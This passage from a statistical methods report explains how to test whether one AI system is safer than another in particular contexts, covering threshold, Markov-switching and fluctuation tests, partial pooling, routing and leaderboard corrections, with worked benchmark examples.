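
If $x$ contains only the type of case, the hypothesis requires the two systems to fail equally often on questions and equally often on agent tasks. This can be nearly true, for example after a small update, even if the two versions fail on different prompts within each type. Giacomini and White explicitly allow the information to be this limited, whereas Zhu and Timmermann concentrate on the case where it consists of all past data. For independent cases and a few fixed contexts, the joint test is therefore a sound test of whether the failure rates are equal in each context. Evaluators should describe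 the hypothesis this way, because the test cannot support the broader claim that nothing known beforehand predicts which system will do better.

The original objection applies again when a system learns during the evaluation. A filter that its developers retrain every week on the last month of attacks behaves much like a moving average. If a bad week of training data makes the filter worse, it will stay worse for several weeks, and the simple $\hat\Omega$ will understate the noise.

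The objection also applies in full to systems that forecast probabilities and are scored by squared error, even if their weights are frozen. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 20% and another gives it 60%. Given both forecasts, the models have the same expected loss only if the true probability is 40%. For their expected losses to be equal in every such case, the true probability must be halfway between the two forecasts whenever they differ. A comparison can still use a few broad contexts, such as the subject of the question. But if the test function includes the forecasts themselves, a significant result may mean only that the best forecast is not always halfway between the two.

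## Finding the contexts in which each system does better

A significant joint test shows that two systems differ in at least one context, but not which system does better in which context. Comparing them separately in each context risks finding differences that aren't real, because with enough contexts, one system will probably appear better somewhere even if the two are equally good everywhere.

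### How searching produces false wins

Suppose evaluators label every case by language, topic and length, and compare two equally safe systems, A and B, in 20 groups of cases. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, as calculated in the background section. There is a 15% chance that A does significantly better in one group and B in another, which would look like a good reason to use both systems.

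The size of the apparent advantage is also misleading. With 50 cases per group, 12% of them discordant, B's largest apparent advantage across the 20 groups will average about 9 percentage points, but its advantage on new cases from the same group will average zero.

Dividing a small evaluation also leaves little evidence in each part. The next table shows how large a difference has to be for significance after a Bonferroni correction when an evaluation of 200 cases, 12% of them discordant, is divided. It uses the normal approximation, which greatly understates the required difference in the last two rows.

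| Contexts | Cases in each | Discordant cases in each | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 2–3 | 22 |
| 20 | 10 | 1–2 | 33 |

### Searching for a cut-off

Evaluators who want to compare short and long prompts need a cut-off, and they may be tempted to choose it after seeing the results. If the systems are equally good at every length, there is no true cut-off, and searching for one will find the length where noise looks most like a difference.

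With a cut-off fixed in advance, the joint test for two groups has a 5% critical value of 5.99. An analyst might instead try every cut-off between the 15th and 85th percentiles of prompt length and report the largest statistic. In a large evaluation of two equally good systems, that statistic will exceed 5.99 about a quarter of the time. A critical value of about 10 would bring the false-positive rate back to 5%.

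Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, developed a test that allows for this search. In its simplest form, the model of the loss differential is

$$d_t=\mu+\theta\cdot\mathbf 1(S_t\ge\gamma)+u_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the context variable, $\gamma$ is the unknown cut-off and $u_t$ is noise. The indicator $\mathbf 1(S_t\ge\gamma)$ is 1 at or above the cut-off and 0 below it. The expected differential is therefore $\mu$ below the cut-off and $\mu+\theta$ above it. The null hypothesis is that both $\mu$ and $\theta$ are zero.

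The test works as follows:

1. For each cut-off between the 15th and 85th percentiles, fit the model and calculate a Wald statistic for the null hypothesis.
2. Take the largest of these statistics, or their average.
3. Multiply each residual from the fitted models by a random number from a standard normal distribution. This removes any real difference but keeps the noise.
4. Recalculate the statistic at every cut-off and again take the largest or the average.
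5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The critical value is the one that only 5% of the simulated results exceed.

When forecasts are correlated, the method sums the random numbers over neighbouring periods so that the simulated noise is correlated too. Evaluators whose cases share templates could adapt the idea by giving all variants of a template the same random number, much as the wild cluster bootstrap reverses the signs of whole clusters.

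Odendahl and colleagues simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts to measure the test's false-positive rate. These are the results at a 5% threshold when the forecasters estimated their models from 50 observations:

| Forecasts in the evaluation | Largest statistic | Average statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 9% | 7% |
| 200 | 7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 6% |

The average is the safer choice in small samples, but with 50 forecasts even its false-positive rate is twice what it should be. In simulations where two forecasts were equally good overall but each was better on one side of the cut-off, an ordinary test of the average difference almost never detected a difference more often than the 5% expected from false positives alone. The new test's power rose quickly with the size of the difference. When one forecast was better by the same amount everywhere, the ordinary test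 had slightly more power.

The model assumes an abrupt change at the cut-off, but the same method works for gradual changes and for variables where both extremes matter. For example, the economists Stock and Watson concluded from a plot of a loss differential that one kind of inflation forecast improves when unemployment is far from its normal level in either direction. Similarly, an AI system might handle medium-length prompts well but fail on very short and very long ones.

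#### When the term spread helps

Odendahl and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of the US equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. One forecast was the average premium over the previous 20 years. The other used the *term spread*, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. The comparison covered 552 months from 1966 to 2011, and the context variable was economic growth.

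The average difference was far from significant (p = 0.57), but the threshold test gave p-values of 0.02 with the largest statistic and 0.03 with the average statistic. The term spread reduced the mean squared error by about 5% when growth was below the estimated cut-off, as it was in 41% of months, and increased it by about 4% when growth was higher.

The evidence supports the conclusion that the term spread forecasts better in low-growth months, but not that the other forecast does better in high-growth months. The term spread's advantage in low-growth months had a t-value of 3.8. Its disadvantage in high-growth months had a Wald statistic of 1.55, well below the 5% critical value of 3.84. Neither figure is adjusted for the search for the cut-off between low and high growth, so even the t-value probably overstates the evidence.

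This result calls for caution for two further reasons. First, the study tested seven predictors of the equity premium, and only the term spread gave a significant result in this comparison. With a Bonferroni correction, its p-value would be 0.14. The result held in three other sample periods, but these overlap heavily with the original one, so they do not independently confirm it. Second, the monthly growth figures come from a data set compiled in 2021. Investors in 1975 did not have them, so the result may explain past performance without giving a rule that anyone could have followed at the time.

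### States that nobody recorded

The threshold test requires a recorded context variable, but sometimes the relevant context is hidden, for example when attackers are running a coordinated campaign that the operator has not noticed. *A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework* (Fossati, 2018) proposes a test for this situation. The test assumes that the world switches between two hidden states, with a fixed probability of leaving each state in each period. The mean and variance of the loss differential can differ between states. The analyst estimates the probabilities, means and variances from the loss differentials alone, then tests whether both means are zero.

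The Markov-switching test helps most when one system is better only in short episodes. In one simulation, the hidden states followed the dates of US recessions since 1960, and one forecast was better only during recessions. The ordinary test of the average had no power to detect this difference, but the Markov-switching test often detected it. The ordinary test had more power when one forecast was always better by the same amount. The Markov-switching test's false-positive rate was close to its nominal level with at least 74 forecasts but too high with 50.

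Fossati also compared two methods of forecasting US output growth over 96 quarters. The second method added an index of economic activity and an estimated probability of recession. The test identified a brief state, lasting about two quarters on average, in which the second method had a much lower squared error, and a long-lasting state in which the methods were about equally accurate. The significant result depended on four quarters in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. The second method was not better in the 2001 recession. Even when the p-value is low, two recessions are weak evidence about the next one.

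Odendahl and colleagues object more generally that Markov-switching tests rely heavily on the assumed distribution of the noise. If a few losses are very large by chance, a model with a calm state and a turbulent state may fit them better than a single normal distribution, and the test may then find states that do not exist. Severity scores in safety evaluations often include a few very large values. The method also needs cases in a meaningful order, since a shuffled evaluation has no episodes to find.

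### Changes over time

The *fluctuation test*, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010, looks for periods in which one system does better. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, explains it as a series of t-tests in a moving window. For a window of $m$ consecutive cases, the statistic is

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt m}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{window}}d_j,$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ is the estimated long-run variance. The analyst moves the window through the evaluation and compares the largest absolute value with a critical value that allows for the many overlapping tests.

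Rossi used the fluctuation test to compare two forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One assumed no change, and the other was based on the difference in interest rates between the two countries. Their mean squared errors since 1973 were almost the same, at 0.0245 and 0.0249. The test showed that the interest-rate forecast was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

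The result depends on the length of the window. In Fossati's comparison of output forecasts, a window of 30% of the sample gave no significant result because it averaged the short recessions with the calm periods around them. A window of 10% gave a significant result, but such short windows usually produce too many false positives.

The fluctuation test is best for gradual changes. For a single sudden change, Rossi recommends the *one-time reversal test*, which tries each possible date for the change and takes the largest statistic, much like the search for a cut-off. An operator could use it on a log of live requests to check whether a provider had updated one of two systems without announcing it. Neither test explains why the difference changed, since a new kind of request could give the same result as a new version of the model.

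### Confidence bands for a whole curve

Instead of dividing prompts into short and long, evaluators can estimate the expected loss differential as a curve over prompt length. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, developed a test for such curves. One system, say B, serves as the benchmark. The null hypothesis is that B is at least as good as A in every context, or

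$$h(x)=\mathrm E[d\mid X=x]\ge 0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Rejecting this hypothesis shows that A is better than B in at least one context, whereas rejecting the one Giacomini and White test shows only that the systems differ.

The analyst first fits a flexible curve $\hat h(x)$ by regressing the loss differential on several functions of the context variable, such as its powers. An ordinary confidence interval at each point would not be enough, because the curve has many points and noise is likely to push it below zero at some of them. The method therefore simulates many random curves with the same noise and records how far each one strays at its worst point. It ignores regions where B is clearly better, which makes the test more powerful. This gives a multiplier $k$ and an upper confidence limit for the lowest point of the true curve:

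$$\min_x\Big[\hat h(x)+k\,\hat\sigma(x)/\sqrt n\Big].$$

Here $\hat\sigma(x)/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the curve at $x$. If the limit is below zero, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that A does better at the values of $x$ where the expression in brackets is negative.

In simulations with 250, 500 and 1,000 observations, the false-positive rate was often below 5%, as the theory predicts for this kind of test. In one setting with 250 observations and strong serial dependence, it reached 8.4%, but an improved estimate of the long-run variance corrected this. The simulated losses were again continuous rather than mostly zero.

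Li and colleagues also compared eight methods of forecasting monthly inflation, four of them based on machine learning. Those four were almost indistinguishable on average, but one of them, bagging, did extremely badly when economic uncertainty was unusually high or low. In a second application, forecasting market volatility, the method that was generally best on average did worse than a very simple one in some conditions.

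These applications use data in time order, but the test does not require that order. *Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (2024) introduced a software command, cspa, that also handles independent cases, which most AI evaluations contain.

The four approaches answer different questions:

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold test | An ordered context variable | A change at an unknown cut-off | Differences related to other variables |
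| Markov-switching test | Cases in time order | Short, repeated episodes with no recorded cause | Constant differences, for which it has less power |
| Fluctuation test | Cases in time order | Long periods in which one system is better | Episodes much shorter than the window |
| Confidence band | A numerical context variable and a few hundred cases | The range of contexts in which a given system is better | Narrow or rarely tested ranges |

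### Supporting a claim that each system wins somewhere

To claim that A is better in one context and B in another, evaluators need a significant difference in each direction. A significant advantage for A in one context and no significant difference in the other is not enough, as the term-spread example showed. With confidence bands, they must run the test twice, once with each system as the benchmark, and reject the null hypothesis both times.

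With only two contexts, this standard is easier to meet than it sounds. The claim is false if either half is false. Suppose evaluators decide in advance to make the claim only if both differences are significant at the 0.05 level and have opposite signs. A false claim would then require a significant result in the wrong direction in at least one context. The risk of this is at most 2.5%, so they don't need a Bonferroni correction. In the previous section's example of single-turn and agent cases, the p-value was 0.039 in each context, which would be enough. But they can't claim anything if only one difference is significant.

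With many contexts, evaluators need *simultaneous intervals*, which all contain their true values at once in 95% of evaluations. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction. For 20 contexts, it extends each interval 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Evaluators can then examine every interval and report any that exclude zero, without choosing the contexts in advance.

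Confirmation on new cases gives stronger evidence. Evaluators can search the first set freely if they write down one context, one cut-off and one expected direction before they collect the second. They then need only one ordinary test. If 12% of cases are discordant, they need about 140 new cases in that context for an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 8 points. The true difference may well be smaller than the one they found, because searching exaggerates differences, and confirming a difference of 4 points would take about 580 cases. The new cases should also come from new sources.

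If new cases are too expensive, evaluators can divide the existing set at random, search one half for contexts in which each system does better, and test those findings on the other half. They should keep all variants of a template in the same half. Dividing the set reduces the power of both the search and the test, so an evaluation with 24 discordant cases may have very little power.

### Partial pooling for small contexts

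Evaluators often have to say something about a context with only 20 cases. They could use those cases alone, which gives a very noisy estimate, or use the average over all contexts, which ignores any real difference. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. If $d_c$ is the observed differential in context $c$ and $\bar d$ is the overall average, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde d_c=w_c\,d_c+(1-w_c)\,\bar d,\qquad w_c=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_c^2},$$

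where $s_c$ is the standard error in that context and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true differentials across contexts. A noisy estimate gets little weight, so it moves most of the way towards the average.

Suppose the average differential is 2 points, $\tau$ is 3 points and 12% of cases are discordant. An observed differential of 10 points in a context with 20 cases has a standard error of 7.7 points and a weight of 0.13, so the pooled estimate is 3.0 points. With 500 cases, the same observation has a weight of 0.79, and the pooled estimate is 8.3 points. Partial pooling therefore removes most of the large differences that appear by chance in small groups.

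In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to AI evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute. Their software fits Bayesian models with several levels, which can represent the language model, a domain such as coding, and a benchmark within that domain. They argue that analysing each domain separately leads evaluators to overstate one language model's advantages in particular domains.

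Their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that pooling changes little when there is plenty of data. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems, the 95% interval for the success rate was 47 to 53% for GPT-4o and 34 to 40% for Claude. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 reading questions, the intervals were 80 to 83% and 75 to 78%. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. Both favoured GPT-4o, so neither analysis gave a reason to use Claude for one kind of task and GPT-4o for the other.

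Pooling should matter more in small evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared multilevel Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a bootstrap that resamples clusters. Stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when it is wrong.

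The choice of prior is a concern with small evaluations. In the GPT-4o and Claude comparison, the prior implies that the standard deviation between benchmarks in a domain is probably below 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The data from thousands of questions easily outweighed this prior, but with 20 cases per context it could hide a large real difference. Data from two or three contexts also provide very little information about $\tau$, so the prior largely determines how much pooling takes place. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to check that its implications are reasonable. NIST's report on benchmark statistics similarly concludes that related models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when they are well specified, but rely on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

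The statistical model for GPT-4o and Claude in the *HiBayES* examples does not suit safety comparisons because it treats their results as unpaired, even though both systems answered the same questions. Applying partial pooling to the loss differentials would keep the benefit of pairing.

The second is a rule under which two models count as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose A fails on 5 of 20 cases and B on 800 of 2,000. With uniform priors, the intervals are about 11 to 47% and 38 to 42%, so the models would count as equivalent although their observed failure rates are 15 points apart. A non-inferiority test with a fixed margin avoids this mistake.

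Partial pooling can also hide a serious safety problem. If B is much less safe than A in one small context, pooling moves the estimate for that context towards the average across contexts and makes B look safer there than it is. This is reasonable for an estimate, but evaluators looking for serious failures should also report the raw counts and collect more cases in any context that looks bad.

### Rankings by type of prompt

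Some recent studies of language models already report results by type of prompt. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) asked people to choose the better of two responses to the same marketing brief. It used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The study estimated one ranking from all votes and three more from the votes on insights, ideas and "wild ideas". The overall strengths ranged from 0.18 to −0.27, so the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. When models are this close, noise alone can easily change their order from one type of prompt to another, especially because each of the three additional rankings uses only part of the votes. A different order is therefore weak evidence that different models are better at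 different tasks, and the intervals for the differences matter more.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) takes the idea much further by training a language model to read a prompt and predict the Bradley-Terry strengths of many models on it, which gives a separate ranking for every prompt. The paper proposes using these rankings to send each prompt to the model most likely to do well. Each ranking is a prediction based on votes about other prompts, since hardly anyone has compared all the models on that exact prompt. Evaluators can check these predictions only in groups, for example by testing whether the predicted winners win more often on new prompts. The votes also measure which answers people prefer, and those may not be safe.

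### From contexts to a choice

Once evaluators have a reliable differential for each context, they can calculate the expected difference in deployment. If $w_c$ now stands for the share of requests in context $c$, the overall differential is

$$\delta=\sum_c w_c\,\delta_c.$$

In the example from the previous section, the differential was −8 points on single-turn cases, which favours A, and +8 points on agent cases, which favours B. If 80% of requests are single-turn, the overall differential is 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 8, or −4.8 points, and A is the better choice. If 20% are single-turn, the overall differential is +4.8 points and B is better.

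The result is less certain than it appears from either figure. The evaluation had 100 single-turn cases and 100 agent cases, and the 80/20 mix puts 80% of the weight on the single-turn cases. The standard error of the reweighted differential is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from −10.2 to +0.6 and includes zero. If the evaluators had known the mix and collected 160 single-turn cases and 40 agent cases, the standard error would have been 2.4 points and the interval would have just excluded zero.

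Operators often don't know the mix exactly, and it may change after launch, but they can calculate the differential for a range of mixes. If single-turn requests make up between 60% and 90% of the total, the estimated differential is between −1.6 and −6.4 points, so A is ahead throughout that range. Reporting the break-even share, here 50%, lets each operator compare it with their own share of single-turn requests.

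### Routing cases between systems

An operator can also use both systems and send each request to the one that does better on that kind of request. Suppose A fails on 2% of single-turn requests and 10% of agent tasks, while B fails on 10% of single-turn requests and 2% of agent tasks. The next table shows the overall failure rates. The last column is for a router that sends 20% of each kind of request to the wrong system.

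| Single-turn requests | A alone | B alone | Perfect router | Router wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Routing helps most when both kinds of request are common. If one kind dominates, even a perfect router is only slightly better than the best single system, and an imperfect router can be worse. The operator also has to maintain and test two systems. Under this report's definition, the router and both models together form a new system, so evaluators should test that system on new cases before relying on these estimates.

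Forecasters can average numerical forecasts instead of choosing one. Fossati cites work by Gibbs and Vasnev, who found that combining inflation forecasts with weights that depended on the predicted probability of each economic state improved accuracy. AI operators usually lack this option because they usually cannot average outputs such as two answers to a medical question.

If the router relies on the wording of a request, an attacker may be able to disguise an agent task as a simple question and reach the system that handles agent tasks less safely. The failure rates in the table apply only if nobody tries this. Evaluators should therefore test attacks on the router, and an operator may prefer to route on facts that a user cannot change, such as whether the system has access to tools.

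### Contexts that were never tested

Reweighting works only for contexts that appear in the evaluation. Suppose the tested requests have the 80/20 mix, with a differential of −4.8 points in A's favour, but 10% of deployment requests are in a language that nobody tested. B would have to be about 43 points safer than A in that language to be safer overall. That is unlikely for ordinary failures, so A is still a sensible choice. If 30% of requests were in the untested language, B would need an advantage of only about 11 points, which is much more plausible. A single catastrophic failure in that language could also outweigh many minor ones elsewhere.

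Statistical models offer limited help with untested contexts. A multilevel model can estimate performance in a new context by assuming that the context resembles the tested ones, but this assumption is least credible for the contexts that evaluators worry about most. A curve fitted to results on prompts of up to 2,000 words cannot reliably predict performance on prompts of 20,000 words.

A router makes this problem easy to overlook, because it sends an unfamiliar request to one of the systems even when there is no evidence about which is safer. Operators can set a rule for these requests in advance, such as referring them to a person or restricting the chosen system's access to tools. They should also log how often the rule applies and add some of those requests to the next evaluation.

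## Comparing many systems and testing repeatedly

Most of the tests described so far compare two systems once. But leaderboards compare dozens of systems, and developers often check results as they arrive or run the same evaluation on every new version. These extra comparisons and checks make it more likely that some system will appear better by chance.

### Why the top of a leaderboard is partly luck

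Suppose ten systems all have a true failure rate of 10% and are tested on the same 200 cases. Each observed rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the correlation between any two systems' losses is 0.5, the lowest of the ten observed rates will average about 7.7%. With 50 such systems, it will average about 6.6%. The top-ranked system looks much safer than the rest, but its expected failure rate on new cases is still 10%. When systems do differ, the leader is usually both good and lucky, so its observed failure rate still tends to be lower than its true rate.

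In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, White (2000) compares data snooping to an old newsletter swindle. The swindler tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received a correct prediction. If the group starts with 1,024 people, one of them will see ten correct predictions in a row and may pay for the eleventh.

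### White's reality check

White's test asks whether the best of many candidates is really better than a benchmark, such as the system now in use. The null hypothesis is that no candidate has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The test works as follows:

1. For each candidate, calculate the benchmark's average loss minus the candidate's. Note the largest of these differentials.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the cases, and use the same draw for every candidate. If the cases are correlated over time, draw blocks of neighbouring cases.
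3. Recalculate each average differential and subtract its original value, which leaves only noise.
4. Record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the original maximum.

All candidates share each draw, so the method preserves the correlations between them. A hundred near-copies of one system therefore raise the critical value very little, whereas a Bonferroni correction would count them as a hundred separate tests.

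White applied the reality check to forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, comparing a constant forecast with all 3,654 models that use three of 29 technical indicators. Over 758 days, the best model had a slightly smaller typical error than the constant forecast. When it was treated as the only model tried, its p-value was 0.11, which some analysts would call borderline. The reality check, which accounts for the search across all 3,654 models, gave a p-value of 0.37.

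A significant result shows only that at least one candidate beats the benchmark. It doesn't identify which other candidates might be just as good, and many comparisons of AI systems have no natural benchmark.

### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, start with all the systems and remove the ones that are clearly worse. The result is a set that contains the best system, or all the best systems if several are tied, with a chosen level of confidence. One version of the procedure uses the paired statistic for every pair of systems:

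$$t_{ij}=\frac{\bar L_i-\bar L_j}{\mathrm{SE}(\bar L_i-\bar L_j)},\qquad T=\max_{i,j}|t_{ij}|.$$

It then repeats three steps:

1. Test whether all remaining systems have the same expected loss, by comparing $T$ with a critical value from the bootstrap.
2. If the test does not reject equality, stop. The remaining systems form the model confidence set.
3. If it does, remove the worse system in the pair with the largest statistic and return to step 1.

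#### An example with four systems

Suppose four systems face the same 200 cases. All four fail on the same ten cases, and every other failure occurs on a case that only one system fails:

| System | Total failures | Failures on cases that only this system fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 15 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

The shared failures cancel out, so the McNemar statistic for a pair depends only on the last column. For D against A, it is (30 − 5)/√(30 + 5), or 4.23. The critical values below are approximate and assume that all pairs are equally noisy.

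| Systems left | Largest statistic | 5% critical value | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4.23 (D against A) | 2.57 | below 0.001 | Remove D |
| A, B, C | 2.24 (C against A) | 2.34 | 0.065 | Stop |

The 95% set therefore contains A, B and C, although C failed on ten more cases than A. An ordinary test of A against C gives a p-value of 0.025, but this pair attracted attention only because its difference was the largest of the three.

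Each system also has an *MCS p-value*, which is the largest p-value in any test up to and including the one that would remove it. The values are below 0.001 for D, 0.065 for C, 0.20 for B and, by convention, 1 for A, the last system left. Readers can use these values to apply their own confidence level. For example, the 90% set contains only A and B. If B's true failure rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than A's, evaluators would need about 940 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

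#### What the surviving set means

A system that stays in the model confidence set (MCS) may still be worse than the best one, because staying in means only that the evaluation could not rule it out. Its MCS p-value is not the probability that it is the best. The set also gives no information about systems left out of the comparison.

Repeated tests usually accumulate false positives, but this procedure avoids that. In a large evaluation, the tests almost always remove the inferior systems first. A best system is at risk of removal only when all the remaining systems are equally good. The next test then has at most a 5% probability of rejecting equality, and if it doesn't reject, the procedure stops.

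The test for equality and the rule for removing systems also have to match. A chi-square test can reject equality because several small differences add up, even if no single system is clearly worse. Hansen and colleagues point out that it is easier to detect a difference among systems than to identify which system is worse. Using the largest pairwise statistic as the test avoids this problem, because the pair that causes the rejection also identifies the system to remove.

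#### Why small evaluations leave many survivors

One of their simulations tested ten systems, with evenly spaced expected losses, on 250 cases. The table shows the average number of systems that remained in the 90% set. The first column gives the gap between the best and worst systems in standard deviations of the loss. For a failure rate near 10%, a gap of 0.32 corresponds to about 9.5 percentage points.

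| Gap between best and worst | Uncorrelated losses | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.32 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.63 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Correlation helps for the same reason that pairing does. Comparing more systems is harder. With 100 systems spread over a gap of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.5, about 44 were not eliminated.

When failures are rare, a test can favour the riskier system, which is worse than failing to rule out many systems. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated forecasts of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. One forecast was correct and the other underestimated the risk. With 251 days of data, the Diebold-Mariano test found the correct forecast significantly better in 0.9% of simulations and significantly worse in 3.8%. Even with 2,500 days, it favoured the correct forecast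 in only 15%. The forecast that underestimates risk scores slightly better on every ordinary day and worse only on the rare bad days, which a short evaluation may not contain. An AI evaluation could have the same bias if its scoring includes a small penalty for unhelpful answers and a large one for rare disasters.

### Holm's correction

Readers of a leaderboard often want to know which pairs of systems differ, as well as which systems might be best. For these pairwise tests, *Holm's correction* gives the same protection against false findings as the Bonferroni correction, but with more power. The analyst sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

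The thresholds can become less strict because each rejection leaves fewer hypotheses that could be true. Suppose $k$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the analyst first reaches a true one, at least $k$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

An equivalent method multiplies the sorted p-values by $K$, $K-1$ and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it. For the four systems above, this gives:

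| Pair | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.00002 | 6 | 0.0001 |
| B and D | 0.0016 | 5 | 0.008 |
| A and C | 0.025 | 4 | 0.10 |
| C and D | 0.025 | 3 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.39 |
| B and C | 0.32 | 1 | 0.39 |

Only D's differences from A and B are significant.

#### Nine models on MMLU

In a case study for the *evalci* library, Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The scores came from the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

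| Models | Gap (points) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The adjusted p-values are identical because they aren't allowed to decrease. Without the correction, all three would have been about 0.02 to 0.03, and each gap would have looked significant.

This does not show that the models in each pair are equally accurate. Only their total scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Chandrahas notes that a paired test would probably find more of the gaps significant. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the p-value for the smallest gap would be about 0.002 before correction, and all three gaps would still be significant after correction.

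#### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes had question-level results for six small open models that answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. Mandujano Reyes estimated all six accuracies at once, using the mixed model described in the section on shared sources.

Before comparing pairs of models, Mandujano Reyes tested whether all six were equally accurate. An analysis of variance that accounted for the shared questions gave strong evidence that they were not (p = 0.0005). The evidence was much weaker when the analysis ignored that the questions were shared (p = 0.013).

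Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in paired tests without correction, and three did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. In the mixed model, two of those three remained significant after Bonferroni's correction. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. It would have passed Holm's correction, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or 0.0038. A p-value this close to the threshold is weak evidence under either correction.

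The elimination procedure uses the same data to identify which models could be the best. With the reported standard error of about 1.3 points for a difference between two models, it removes the bottom three and leaves Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Yi-6B-Chat. Neither analysis accounts for a model doing unusually well in particular subjects, so both may overstate the evidence.

Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally accurate models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but tests that share a model tend to be wrong together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

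### Several systems in several contexts

The best system may also depend on the context. Borup and Thyrsgaard extend Giacomini and White's test to more than two systems. They take the difference in loss between each pair of neighbours in a list of $k+1$ systems and multiply it by each of the $q$ context variables. They then test whether all $qk$ products have mean zero. The order of the list does not affect the result. With four systems and two context variables, the statistic has six degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 12.6.

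The number of estimates the test needs grows quickly as systems and context variables are added. Ten systems and four context variables give 36 averages, and the analyst has to estimate 666 variances and covariances. Borup and Thyrsgaard therefore set small covariances to zero, which kept the false-positive rate close to its nominal level in their simulations. A second adjustment increases the statistic when one of the averages is very large, so that many irrelevant averages don't obscure it.

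One procedure for choosing a system predicts each system's loss in the current context and ranks the systems by predicted loss. If a joint test finds a difference between them, the procedure removes the lowest-ranked system and repeats the test until it finds no difference. The remaining systems form the best set. In forecasts of US share-price volatility, four related methods did not differ significantly in average accuracy (p = 0.39), but three of them were in the best set mostly after days when prices fell, and the fourth mostly after other days.

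Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, object that this rule can remove a system on weak evidence. A clear difference in one context can make the joint test significant, and the rule then chooses a winner in every context, even those with almost no evidence of a difference. They showed this with 500 simulated cases, two methods and two equally common contexts. One method was better by 0.5 in the first context, and the other was better by 0.025 in the second, where the noise in each loss had a standard deviation of 1. In about 40% of simulations, the joint test and decision rule dropped the better method in the second context.

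Their alternative is to run the model confidence set separately in each context. In the simulation above, a separate test in the second context found a difference only 6% of the time, so both methods would usually have stayed in the set for that context. The joint test has an advantage when both contexts have real differences. When the differences were 0.2 in opposite directions, it detected a difference in 51% of simulations, compared with 36% for a test in one context.

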